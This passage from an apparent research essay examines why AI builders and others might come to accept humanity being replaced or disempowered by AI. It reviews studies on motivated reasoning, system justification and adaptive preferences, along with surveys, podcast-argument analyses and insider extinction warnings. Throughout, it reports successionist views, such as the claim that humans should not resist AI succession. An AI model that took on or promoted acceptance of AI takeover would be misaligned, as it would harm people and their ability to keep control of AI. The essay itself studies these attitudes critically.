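Investors also took more risk when a stranger could get hurt than when nobody could, by nearly 5 points. When they knew the exact odds, and so had no room for wishful estimates, the stranger's presence made them slightly more cautious. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues infer that concern for the stranger made the investors optimistic, and that they acted on this optimism without knowing they were fooling themselves. The experiment had only 54 investors, all of whom played the version with a stranger first, and the researchers call for a replication. *Motivated beliefs, social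 preferences, and limited liability in financial decision-making* (Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa, 2022) reports a related pattern. Among investors with no liability for a client's losses, those who cared more about other people were more optimistic.

If the same thing happens in AI companies, conscientious builders may underestimate the danger most, because a callous colleague has no guilt to ease. But the investors eased their guilt by deciding that the stranger's loss was unlikely. Nobody asked whether they had also come to think the loss didn't matter, and their caution when they knew the odds suggests they still thought it did. So this experiment supports the idea that builders talk themselves into a lower estimate of the risk, not that they come to accept replacement by AI.

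### Stakes that last for weeks or years

*Valuing Peace* (2019) reports a field experiment by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo. Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for several weeks. The voters who received assets shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process.

Jha and Shayo argue that the voters had no direct financial reason to vote differently, even though their new politics seemed to suit their portfolios, because one vote would hardly change the value of anybody's shares. Owning the assets also made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict, so they may have changed their minds partly because they learned something. An engineer with stock options may similarly read more about AI and become more hopeful for good reasons. Researchers could use the same design to give ordinary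 people shares in AI companies and ask them some months later how bad AI replacement would be.

Land is a longer-lasting stake. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Di Tella and colleagues of squatters, some of whom gained property rights for nearly random reasons. The new owners came to hold more pro-market beliefs. Of these results, this one comes closest to a change of ideology, but it has the same ambiguity, because the owners also had years to see what ownership could do for a family.

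### Choosing, judging and remembering evidence

Having a stake in a question can affect people's beliefs by influencing what they read, how they judge it, and what they remember later. In *Self-Persuasion*, debaters thought of more arguments for their assigned side than for the other, which partly explained why they believed that side.

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026) reviews how large the bias is at each of these points. Herd studied cognitive biases for a US intelligence research programme before moving to AI alignment. The bias in choosing what to read is large. A 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of material that agrees with the reader, which means about two people in three would pick an article they agree with over one they don't.

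The bias in judging is more moderate. Herd reports an effect of about half a standard deviation from a meta-analysis of studies of political bias. He says this means people typically rate evidence 8% to 16% higher when they like the conclusion, such as a 4 instead of a 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The bias in memory is smaller and less reliable. In some studies, people remembered evidence they liked about 10% better than evidence they disliked, but other studies found no difference or the opposite.

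These figures come mostly from studies that compared people who already disagreed, usually about politics, rather than assigning them views. Two people with different background beliefs can judge the same article differently even if neither wants a particular conclusion to be true. Experiments designed to isolate the effect of wanting a conclusion suggest that it accounts for some of the bias, but the figures above include both causes.

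Herd's main claim is that the biases compound, because each step feeds the next. He gives each bias a number that multiplies the odds of a belief. For a typical person, he uses 1.25 for how they frame the question, 1.9 for choosing evidence, 1.12 for judging it and 1.1 for remembering it. Together they multiply the odds by about 2.9, so a belief that deserves even odds would end up at about 74%. Herd then adds similar factors for the influence of other people, and reduces the total somewhat because the biases don't always push in the same direction. With these changes, the same belief ends up at 86% for a typical person and 58% for a very careful one.

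Herd presents these numbers as rough guesses, and several of them are weak. There is no data for the framing factor or for most of the social ones. People can rate an article 12% higher without letting it move their odds by 12%, and someone who knows that they mostly read one side can allow for that. A reader of Herd's post added that people who have already examined many arguments against their view and found them poor are right to give the next one less weight, which would look like bias in an experiment.

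The debating study offers a rough check on Herd's estimate, because it measured belief after several of these steps. The two sides ended 7 points apart, so each moved about 3.5 points from the middle, which multiplies the odds by about 1.15. A fair comparison leaves out Herd's largest factor, choosing what to read, because the debaters couldn't do that, but his other three factors still multiply to about 1.5. On this evidence, he overestimates the compounding for a short task. Compounding could still be much greater over years, when people also choose their reading, their friends and their employer.

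### Whether expertise protects

AI researchers know far more about AI than the public does, and many have read about cognitive bias, but this knowledge may not make them less vulnerable to it.

Arguing for a side seems to shift people's beliefs towards it, even among lawyers, who learn to argue for clients without believing them. In 2020, David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger reported ten experiments in which an incentive to argue for someone changed people's beliefs about that person's character and guilt. The effect appeared among practising lawyers as well as novices, and it persisted when people had a financial reason to be accurate. Spamann cites a survey by Eigen and Listokin in which law students were biased towards their own side of a mock case, even though they had typically spent more than 30 hours working on it.

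The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 among more experienced ones, but experience made no difference to how strong debaters thought their side's case was. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the better-informed debaters may have been the ones who kept debating. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on either measure.

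The debating community evidently knew about the bias, but that didn't prevent it either. Schwardmann and colleagues asked the competitions' judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, to predict how far the two sides would diverge. At the online events they predicted a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, and the real gap was 7.8. AI researchers who can explain motivated reasoning may be no less prone to it.

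Herd writes that knowledge and intelligence usually neither reduce nor increase people's bias toward what they want to believe. Another theory holds that expertise makes the bias worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. Its best-known support came from Dan Kahan and colleagues, who reported that people who were good with numbers were more divided along political lines when they interpreted data on gun control. According to Herd, findings of this kind have not replicated.

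A 2006 study by Taber and Lodge, which Herd describes, points the other way. Participants had extra time to evaluate political arguments. The most knowledgeable and committed gave ratings that differed by 30% to 40%, and they used much of the time to attack arguments they disliked. But their strong opinions, rather than their knowledge, may have caused this.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in a 2009 paper, which Herd also discusses, that expert judgment is most reliable when experts get quick, clear feedback, as chess players and firefighters do. Nobody gets such feedback about whether AI will take over, and no outcome could prove a researcher wrong for thinking a takeover would be fine.

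### How far the results reach

These experiments changed people's forecasts, estimates of fact, judgments of fair compensation and political opinions, mostly by modest amounts. None tested whether people could be led to accept human extinction, so they don't show that a salary can make someone approve of it who would otherwise be horrified.

In the Berlin experiment, investors' stakes biased how they read the evidence when it was ambiguous, but not when it was clear. When the grid contained 120 red dots out of 400, investors gave the investment a 10% chance of succeeding whether or not a stranger would share the loss. When it contained 215, slightly more than half, they put the chance at 59% if they bore the loss themselves and 68% if a stranger bore most of it.

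Most people find it fairly clear that human extinction would be bad. But accepting replacement by AI often depends on much more open questions, such as whether AI systems will be conscious or will care about anything we would recognize as worthwhile. A builder's stake in AI could make them a little too confident that the answer to each is yes. They could then reason logically from those answers to the view that replacement would be acceptable, without any change in their basic values.

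Even a modest effect could matter across a whole industry, because it would change the minds of people who were already close to acceptance. Suppose that attitudes to human extinction follow a bell curve, and that the most favourable 8% of people call it good, roughly the share that Coleman and colleagues found in their surveys. If a career in AI shifted everyone in the industry by a quarter of a standard deviation, as an assigned side did to the debaters' factual beliefs, the share would rise to about 12%. About two thirds of those people would have held the view without the career. If the shift were as small as the one in the debaters' donations before the debate, the share would be about 9%, and nearly all of them would have held the view anyway. If the shift matched the laboratory average of 0.87 standard deviations, the share would be about 30%, and most of them would hold the view because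 of their work.

We can't tell from the experiments which of these figures is closest for builders. A builder has much more at stake than the participants did, but the builder's belief is also likely to be much harder to change.

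## How common acceptance is among AI builders and whether it serves them

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI builders on whether replacement by AI would be bad. The most specific figures are the impressions of one AI researcher, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Critch thinks about 5% of AI professionals would embrace human extinction because they believe AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10% are comfortable with it because they believe AI will be morally superior.

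### How far to trust Critch's figures

In 2024 Critch gave a looser range, estimating that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. The two sets of figures don't quite match, since 5% and 10% add up to 15% if nobody belongs to both groups. But both sets are guesses, so we can't expect them to agree much more closely.

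Critch's hundreds of conversations were not a random sample, because he talked to colleagues he happened to know. He may overestimate how common acceptance is, since a colleague who hopes for human extinction is easier to remember than one who doesn't. But some people who accept extinction will have kept quiet about it, and we can't tell which error is larger. Critch's theory of how humanity could end also depends on these people. He expects a small but increasingly powerful minority to let an economy that serves machines crowd out the one that serves humans, until everyone is dead.

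The minority Critch describes is a mixed group. Some see AI systems as humanity's children, and some want humanity punished for what it has done to the planet. Others care more about their own goals than about what happens to everyone else, and Critch compares them to tobacco companies that get rich by making people sick. This last group may not think AI replacement is good at all, in which case they have no comforting belief for the builder's hypothesis to explain.

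Even if Critch's numbers are right, builders may not be unusual. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 7% to 9% of ordinary people called human extinction good, and 30% to 34% did not call it bad. Critch's combined figure for builders is 15%. If being "comfortable" with extinction means thinking it good, builders are about twice as likely as the public to be comfortable with it, and a shift of about 0.37 standard deviations on the bell curve from the previous section would account for the difference. If it only means not thinking it bad, builders are about half as likely as the public to be comfortable with it.

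Critch's figures also leave out people who would accept losing control to AI but not human extinction. AI Frontiers describes a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss digital minds that get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. One compromise in the paper gives those minds 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. Humans would survive but would have little control. Someone could accept that arrangement and still truthfully answer that extinction would be terrible. If people like this count as accepting replacement by AI, acceptance could be a good deal more common than Critch's figures imply.

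AI Frontiers itself makes the bigger claim that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, counting everyone's equally, whatever the species. If AI systems could be much happier than humans, that principle might favour replacing us with them. But the evidence is mostly a list of marriages and a shared house that connect leading Anthropic staff with effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. Someone's general moral theory is a poor guide to their view of a particular outcome, especially one that most of the theory's followers would want to avoid.

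Journalists have found some influential people in the AI industry who accept replacement by AI. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls them the "cheerful apocalyptics". Such reporting can show that these people exist and that some are influential, but not how common they are, because a reporter writing about them goes looking for them.

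### Surveys that ask only about the odds

Researchers who survey AI experts tend to ask how likely a catastrophe is. At one recent AI safety summit, attendees put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 34% on average, with a median of 25%. These estimates don't show whether respondents would accept such an outcome, since a successionist and a horrified safety researcher could both have answered 25%. The question also combines extinction and disempowerment, which a person might judge very differently.

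In another survey, 111 AI experts reported how well they knew the research on AI safety and how much the risks worried them. Those who knew least also worried least. One innocent explanation for calm in the industry, then, is that many builders have never studied the arguments. A critic could answer that they avoid the arguments because they don't want to be convinced, and people do tend to choose reading that agrees with them. Either way, those builders are calm because they think a catastrophe is unlikely, and the survey doesn't show how bad they think it would be.

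Builders might not answer a direct question about replacement honestly, since acceptance is unpopular. Pollsters get around this problem with a list experiment. Half the builders would see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half would see the same four plus "it would be fine if AI replaced humanity". If the second group agreed with 0.1 more statements on average, that would mean about 10% of them accept replacement, without any individual having to admit it.

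However, the method needs a lot of people. Even with 2,000 builders in each half, the estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 10% from 30%, but hardly 10% from 5%. Researchers would also have to run the same experiment on similar people outside AI, such as programmers at banks, to find out whether builders are different.

### What people argue about in public

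We have good evidence about the arguments that people in and around AI make in public, and those arguments are seldom about whether human extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that has featured many leading AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's arguments about AI into premises and sort the premises into five types.

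They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs. For each pair that conflicted, the models looked for the premises on which the two guests disagreed, and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
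|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What words mean | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and forecasts, and only 11% were over values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, are a typical pair. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one.

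Even 11% probably overstates how often guests disagree about how bad extinction would be, because the category also covers judgments about what people should do. One pair matched Bostrom with Guillaume Verdon, who has argued that staying attached to the human form would hold back the growth of intelligence. One disagreement between them that was counted as a matter of values was whether estimates of the risk justify acting on it. People can disagree about that and still agree that extinction would be a disaster.

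People often leave their values unstated, though, and a guest who would welcome AI replacement has good reason to talk about forecasts instead. Koçak and colleagues tried to address this by having the models fill in premises that an argument needs but the guest never stated. More than 40% of the value premises came from this step. But a model may well fill the gap with the usual assumption that extinction is bad, which would hide a guest's private view to the contrary. Koçak and colleagues also cite a separate project in which small groups of opposing experts argued about AI risk for months, long enough that an unusual moral view would be harder to hide. Those experts, too, disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

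Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and they point out that what someone says in public may differ from the reasoning that led to the opinion. The results therefore can't show that builders' optimism is free of motive. But they do suggest that the public case for carrying on with AI rests mostly on forecasts, so a builder's stake would affect that case mainly by making the forecasts more optimistic.

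### Acceptance among the podcast guests

Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal arguments on each side, including those about whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. The most common optimistic argument on that question is that AI will protect us from threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Four guests argued that machines could carry life and a human legacy into space even if biological humans died, which is closer to a consolation than an endorsement of replacement.

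Only one argument in the catalogue comes close to open acceptance. A guest reasoned that if AI wiped out humans, it would probably do so for some higher purpose, and the universe could go on doing something interesting. On this view an engineered plague would be worse, since it would leave nothing interesting behind. The catalogue contains about 100 optimistic arguments about existential risk, so even if we count the four consolations, about 5% of them lean towards acceptance. (That happens to be one of Critch's numbers, but the podcast's host chose the guests, and they knew they were speaking to a large audience.)

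Far more guests predicted replacement than approved of it. Six argued that AI will make humans obsolete and become the successor species, and the models classed those arguments as pessimistic.

Some guests accused the other side of motivated thinking. Six blamed the slow progress of AI safety on complacency and denial, including among researchers who find the risks too unsettling to face. One optimist attributed talk of extinction to men who have always been the smartest person around and now feel threatened by a smarter machine. The pessimists accused builders of refusing to see the danger, not of seeing it and approving of it.

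### Company leaders, engineers and academics

If having a stake in AI affects what people say about it, speakers from industry should differ from academics. Koçak and colleagues found that they did, after controlling for topic. Industry leaders had about 60% higher odds than academics of an optimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one, and about 43% lower odds of a pessimistic one. Technical people in industry were not reliably more optimistic than academics, but their odds of a pessimistic conclusion were about 55% lower.

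Leaders usually have the most money at stake, so their extra optimism fits the idea that self-interest shapes belief. But their job also requires them to sound confident in interviews, whatever they think in private. Selection could produce the same pattern, since researchers who expect AI to go badly are less likely to start AI companies. The comparison also pools every topic the guests discussed, from unemployment to deepfakes, and may not hold for extinction alone.

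More importantly for acceptance, the comparison is about how well people expect AI to turn out. An executive who says that AI will cure diseases and create jobs is also predicting that humans will be around to benefit. If self-interest explains that optimism, it has made the executive more hopeful about humanity's future, and someone who expects humanity to do well has little need to make peace with extinction.

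### What a company stands to gain

AI companies want customers, regulators and future employees to believe that their products are safe, which is harder when an employee says publicly that human extinction would be fine. Michael Druggan, for example, posted opinions on X while working at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AI Frontiers describes these opinions as accelerationist, meaning that he sided with people who want intelligence to grow as fast as possible and regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Shortly afterwards he announced that he no longer worked at xAI, because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

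This is a single case, and Druggan's short explanation leaves out how the company saw it. But it fits AI Frontiers' inference that companies understand the risk to their reputation and that accelerationists in the industry generally keep quiet as a result. If so, saying openly that AI should replace humanity is bad for an employee's income.

Some people can say they accept replacement by AI without worrying much about a manager reading their remarks. AI Frontiers quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that "we should not resist succession", and it repeats a report that Larry Page, the billionaire former chief executive of Google, called digital life the natural and desirable next step. Acceptance may look like a belief held mainly by the industry's most eminent people simply because they can voice it safely.

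Quiet acceptance could still be useful to a company, because an engineer who wouldn't mind AI replacing humanity has less reason to resign in protest or campaign for a slowdown. But an engineer who thinks the danger is tiny also has less reason to do these things, and can speak publicly for the company. A company would therefore prefer its engineers to think the risk is low than to accept replacement.

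### Money and self-respect

Financial interest also gives a builder more reason to believe the risk is low than to accept extinction, because only the first belief makes the money look safer. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and owns shares that will be worth $5 million if it doesn't. The shares are worth nothing to a dead engineer, so their expected value is $4.5 million. Deciding that extinction would be fine changes neither that figure nor the engineer's chance of dying. Deciding that the risk is only 1% raises the expected value to $4.95 million and removes most of the fear.

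If AI systems took control but kept humans alive and respected their property, people with large holdings in AI companies could be extremely rich, though powerless. A shareholder who expected this form of replacement would have a financial reason to find it acceptable. Researchers studying whether money affects builders' views should therefore ask about loss of control separately from extinction, and check whether builders with more shares are less worried about losing control.

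Self-respect may better explain acceptance of extinction. A builder who believes that the machines will be better than us can see even dangerous work as a contribution to something great. The builder can then feel proud of the job now, whether or not they survive or their shares turn out to be worth anything.

The two attitudes in Critch's estimates would serve builders to different degrees. The view that "almost every species goes extinct eventually" might excuse a builder but doesn't make hastening extinction admirable, while the view that "AI will be morally superior" makes the builder a benefactor. If Critch is right that the second view is about twice as common as the first, builders may prefer it because it is more flattering, because it is the better argument, or both. Being good at surviving is a strange reason to deserve the future, whereas many people would at least consider moral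 superiority as a reason. We can't determine from the estimates which explanation is right.

Druggan's departure counts more against protecting his salary as a motive than against self-respect. People don't protect their salary by posting opinions that lose them their job, although he may not have foreseen that the posts would. The posts don't rule out self-respect, since a person can take pride in an unpopular opinion and enjoy defending it. They are equally consistent with a conviction that he based on reasons and considered important enough to share.

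### Insiders who warn of extinction

Many insiders talk about extinction as a danger, which people who accepted it would not do. When Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, reposted it and said that Coxon was correct about what staff believe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, warned that "most people could die". He gave this warning while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

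Some critics regard talk of extinction as advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. That might explain an occasional warning from a chief executive, but it doesn't explain Coxon well, since he accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. The attention was not obviously good for business either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described lawmakers, investors and millions of other people asking why companies were racing to build something that their own staff thought could destroy everyone.

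Some of the people who give these warnings have more to lose by them than others. Hubinger and Christiano work on safety, which is worth doing because of the danger. A high estimate of the risk can therefore support their self-respect, and it gives Christiano a good reason to join OpenAI. Coxon had no such reason to exaggerate, because he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. Believing in the danger reflected badly on his three years of work, and he lost his job by acting on that belief. He gained an enormous audience, but he can hardly have counted on that.

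In the statement that TechSpot (2026) quoted, Coxon also explained why his former colleagues carry on. He said that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. As he describes them, neither group thinks that AI replacement would be acceptable. They avoid the builder's conflict in two of the easier ways, the first group by not dwelling on the risk and the second by trusting themselves more than their rivals.

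This is one former employee's account of the general mood at two large companies. It and Critch's estimates could both be accurate, because 10% of a team of 20 is only two people, who might never have told Coxon what they thought. Builders who fear extinction have a reason to speak out, since they hope to prevent it. Those who would be content with it have less reason to, and what happened to Druggan gives them a reason to stay quiet.

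## How outcomes become more attractive when they seem certain

Many people who expect AI to take over have never worked on it, so if they come to accept being replaced, the reason can't be dissonance over having helped build it. System justification theory may fit them better, because it concerns how people come to accept arrangements that others have made for them.

### Why people might defend what harms them

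John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced the theory in a 1994 paper on stereotypes. They proposed that people hold stereotypes partly because they want to see their society as fair and legitimate. Psychologists had mostly assumed that people hold stereotypes to feel better about themselves or their own group, but that can't explain why members of badly treated groups often believe unflattering stereotypes about themselves.

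These motives are compatible for a rich man, because if society is fair, he and people like him deserve their money. They conflict for a poor man, since a fair society would mean that he and his neighbours deserve to be poor. He might still prefer to believe that society is fair, even though this hurts his pride. He depends on this society and can't leave it, and thinking every day that it cheats him would make him angry without making him any richer.

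The strongest form of system justification theory implies that the worst-off should defend the system most, because they have the most discomfort to relieve. Mark Brandt tested this in 2013 on surveys of about 150,000 people and found little support for it. Jost and Banaji's basic claim requires only that some people think better of a system than they would if they didn't have to live with it.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) point out in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* that dissonance researchers mostly study outcomes that people caused and that have already happened. System justification should also apply to outcomes that people didn't choose and that haven't happened yet. AI replacement would be such an outcome for most of the public.

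### Elections and tuition fees

Kay and colleagues surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each questionnaire began with a forecast attributed to a group of experts said to have predicted the last four elections to within 1%. Some people read that Al Gore would win by 51% to 43%, some read that George W. Bush would win by the same margin, and the rest read forecasts of a narrower win or a tie. Everyone then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

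Republicans found a Gore presidency more desirable when it seemed more likely, and a Bush presidency less desirable when it seemed less likely. Democrats also found a Gore presidency less desirable when it seemed less likely, but their increase in favor of a Bush presidency when it seemed more likely fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no reliable change. Devaluing something out of reach is known as "sour grapes", after the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Kay and colleagues call the opposite, finding merit in something unwelcome but likely, "sweet lemons".

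People can also infer from a forecast of the vote what other voters think, which could change their minds even if they feel no need for comfort. In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues therefore used a decision that students couldn't vote on. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. Some students were told of a rise and others of a cut, either very large or very small.

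Students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it was, whether it was a rise or a cut. Likelihood did not affect their ratings of small changes. Kay and colleagues conclude that people rationalize only what matters to them. Students still much preferred cuts to rises, so a large rise was less unwelcome when it seemed likely, but it was still unwelcome.

The experiment had 12 versions, with about 17 students reading each one. A separate group of students read the same statements and rated the likelihood of the change at 4.3 out of 9 in the 20% version and only 6.0 in the 80% version. Even the students who read the most confident forecast were probably far from certain, so the experiment can't show how certainty would have affected them.

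Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment, and earlier attempts to find the effect had mixed results. William and Claire McGuire did not find it in 1991, though Kay and colleagues suggest that the events in that study, such as more expensive tickets for sports matches, were too trivial for people to need comfort. Tom Pyszczynski reported in 1982 that people thought less of a large lottery prize when they were unlikely to win it, but he found little evidence of sweet lemons, the effect that would lead a person who dreads AI replacement to like it more as it seems more likely.

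Surveys without an experiment would be hard to interpret. In several older studies, people's ratings of how likely and how desirable events were correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5. Rationalization would produce this, but so would wishful thinking, in which people expect an event because they want it. If a survey found that people who consider AI replacement likely also dislike it less, some of them may have liked the idea first and come to expect it later.

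### Choices that nobody can undo

How people feel about a likely outcome also seems to depend on whether it can be reversed. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs in a darkroom. Each student printed two personally meaningful pictures and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. A few days later, the students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to those who could. Another group, who only predicted their feelings, expected no such difference.

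Students who knew that the choice was final may have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment with art posters. This time, students chose a poster before learning whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange it had moved it up their ranking of nine posters by about 0.7 places on average, while those who could had barely moved it. Only 29 students took part in this comparison, though *Reversible decisions* (2013) treats the effect as established and reports three more studies of what causes it.

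Gilbert and Ebert argue that people first try to change what they don't like, and work on their feelings only when that fails. For example, after a boring evening, someone won't call a date again, but will decide that a spouse's dullness goes with a good heart. They quote Adam Smith's remark that people "accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation". AI replacement would be about as permanent as any situation, and a person who thinks all attempts to stop it have failed can only work on their feelings.

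However, the students chose between two things they liked, and growing fond of one's own photograph is very different from growing fond of a disaster. The students who made predictions may be more relevant. They didn't foresee that losing the option to change their minds would affect them. People who are sure they could never accept AI replacement may likewise misjudge how they would feel if they lost all hope of preventing it.

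### A certain ban and a likely one

People also tend to react in the opposite way, resisting a restriction and valuing the forbidden thing more because of it. Psychologists have called this reactance since the 1960s. A ban on a book, for example, can make people want to read it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that certainty determines which reaction occurs.

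They first tested this on 76 students, all of whom read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that it would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably. The second difference was just short of statistical significance overall. Both differences were reliable among frequent drivers, but people who rarely drove showed neither.

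The students might have inferred that a law certain to take effect had no opponents and was therefore a good one. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States. The other half read about the same ban in India, which wouldn't affect them but gave them the same clues about its merits. When the ban was certain, people who read about the United States said that phoning while driving mattered less to them than people who read about India did. When the ban was not certain, the United States group said it mattered more to them than the India group did. It made no difference whether the chance that officials would reject the ban was reasonable or quite small.

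The comparison with India makes this experiment stronger evidence of a motive than the speed-limit one. But it had only about 32 people in each of its eight groups, and no one seems to have directly replicated it either. Some of the same researchers published further work on the question in 2013, but work by independent laboratories would be a better check.

The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Kay and colleagues. In that study, students viewed a large tuition rise more favorably when its likelihood went from 20% to 80%, though it never became certain, whereas drivers resisted a ban that was very likely. One possible explanation is that the drivers read about a vote that officials might still lose, so they could hope for that result. The students read about an estimate based on economic trends, which are harder to root against. If so, the probability matters less than whether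 anyone could still stop the outcome.

### Ninety per cent and certainty

These experiments suggest different predictions about AI. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carol would ordinarily dislike AI replacement equally. Ada has never considered whether it will happen, Ben thinks there is a 90% chance, and Carol is certain it will. If Laurin and colleagues are right, acceptance should rise sharply only near certainty, so Carol should mind AI replacement least and Ben should mind it even more than Ada does. If people instead like an outcome more as it becomes more likely, as the students did, Ben should mind it less than Ada but more than Carol.

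Warnings from within the industry look more like the first pattern, since people such as Evan Hubinger take the risk of extinction seriously and are alarmed by it. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, finds extinction unacceptable. These views can be consistent, because people could decide not to build AI they can't control, and he may think extinction is certain only if they build it.

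But people who expect a preventable disaster also have an ordinary reason to resist it, since they might succeed. Those who are certain it will happen have no such reason, so Carol's forecast explains her resignation without any bias. She would be rationalizing if she also began to think the outcome was less bad because it was coming. Researchers would therefore have to ask people how bad AI replacement would be, because asking whether they resist it would mostly measure whether they think resistance can work.

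The lab employee who spoke to Teslo was resigned to rule by an AI but did not prefer it, and said it would at least be better than everyone dying. That remark could be a sweet lemon rationalization, but it is hard to tell because the remark is also true by almost anyone's values.

Few people who follow AI are as certain as Carol, and the average forecast among attendees at the recent AI safety summit was far from certain. If people come to accept an outcome because it seems certain, this process can explain only a small part of the acceptance among people with views like theirs. It would matter more among people who say that nobody can stop progress. According to Laurin and colleagues, how absolute a restriction seems may matter much more than how absolute it is, so a confident slogan might have the same effect as a good argument.

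The same reasoning suggests that acceptance could disappear quickly. Writing during the uprisings in the Middle East, Laurin and colleagues speculated that people rationalize a regime that seems permanent until they see a similar one fall. One guess, which events could test, is that a treaty that demonstrably stopped one dangerous AI project might likewise lead people who had accepted replacement to stop accepting it.

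An experiment could separate the effect of an outcome's likelihood from the effect of people's ability to prevent it, without frightening anyone about extinction. Some residents of a city could read that an AI system will take over most decisions about the city's budget, and others that it probably will. Half of each group would also read that a council vote could still prevent the takeover, and the other half that rising costs leave no alternative. If Laurin and colleagues are right, people should object most when they read that a vote could still stop it. If only likelihood matters, mentioning a vote should make little difference.

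### Sour grapes and changed values

The philosopher Jon Elster took the fable of the fox and the grapes as the starting point for his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what a person can get, without the person noticing or controlling the change. He contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own character, as Stoics and Buddhists do when they train themselves to want less.

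Suppose two violinists have to give up their careers because of hand injuries. The first starts saying that concert life was shallow and that she never cared for it much. The second grieves, asks herself what she loved about music, and finds that she can have a good deal of it by teaching. Both now want a concert career less than before, but only the second recognizes what she lost and knows why she changed her mind. If surgeons repaired their hands, the first might suddenly stop thinking that concerts were shallow. The second might also go back on stage, but she wouldn't have to revise her opinion of concerts.

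A person who expects AI to take over could rationalize that outcome or sincerely reconsider their values. One person may decide that humans were always too cruel to deserve the future, having never thought so while the future seemed secure. Another may still think the loss of human control terrible but, on reflection, come to care more about whether the minds that follow are conscious and treat each other well. The second person's values changed under pressure, but that doesn't make them a rationalization, because they may still rest on reasons.

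People can't easily tell whether they are rationalizing, because they often don't notice that they are fooling themselves. Paying attention may help. Magic Lab's *Rationalization*, a web page about Kristin Laurin's research, notes that people find it harder to rationalize when they can catch themselves doing it. Someone who can say "I only began to think this when I lost hope" has at least considered whether they are rationalizing.

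The fox in the fable still likes sweet grapes, but he has changed his mind about a question of fact, whether these grapes are sweet. Someone resigned to AI replacement can do the same, without adopting new values, by deciding that humanity was heading for ruin anyway or that AI systems will surely be happy and wise. In the debating experiments, taking a side also changed factual beliefs more easily than donations, so people may more often come to accept replacement by changing their beliefs about the facts than by changing their values.

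The forum post *Overly convenient clusters* suggests that believing an outcome is certain may be convenient. If the fox can stop wanting the grapes once he thinks they are out of reach, he has a motive to decide that they are, even if he might have reached them with a ladder. Campaigning against AI replacement is tiring and likely to disappoint. A person who decides that nobody can stop replacement has an excuse not to try, and can start finding its good points. The rationalization would then begin with the forecast, and anyone who accepts the forecast and examines only the person's values will miss it.

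### Self-interest and group interest

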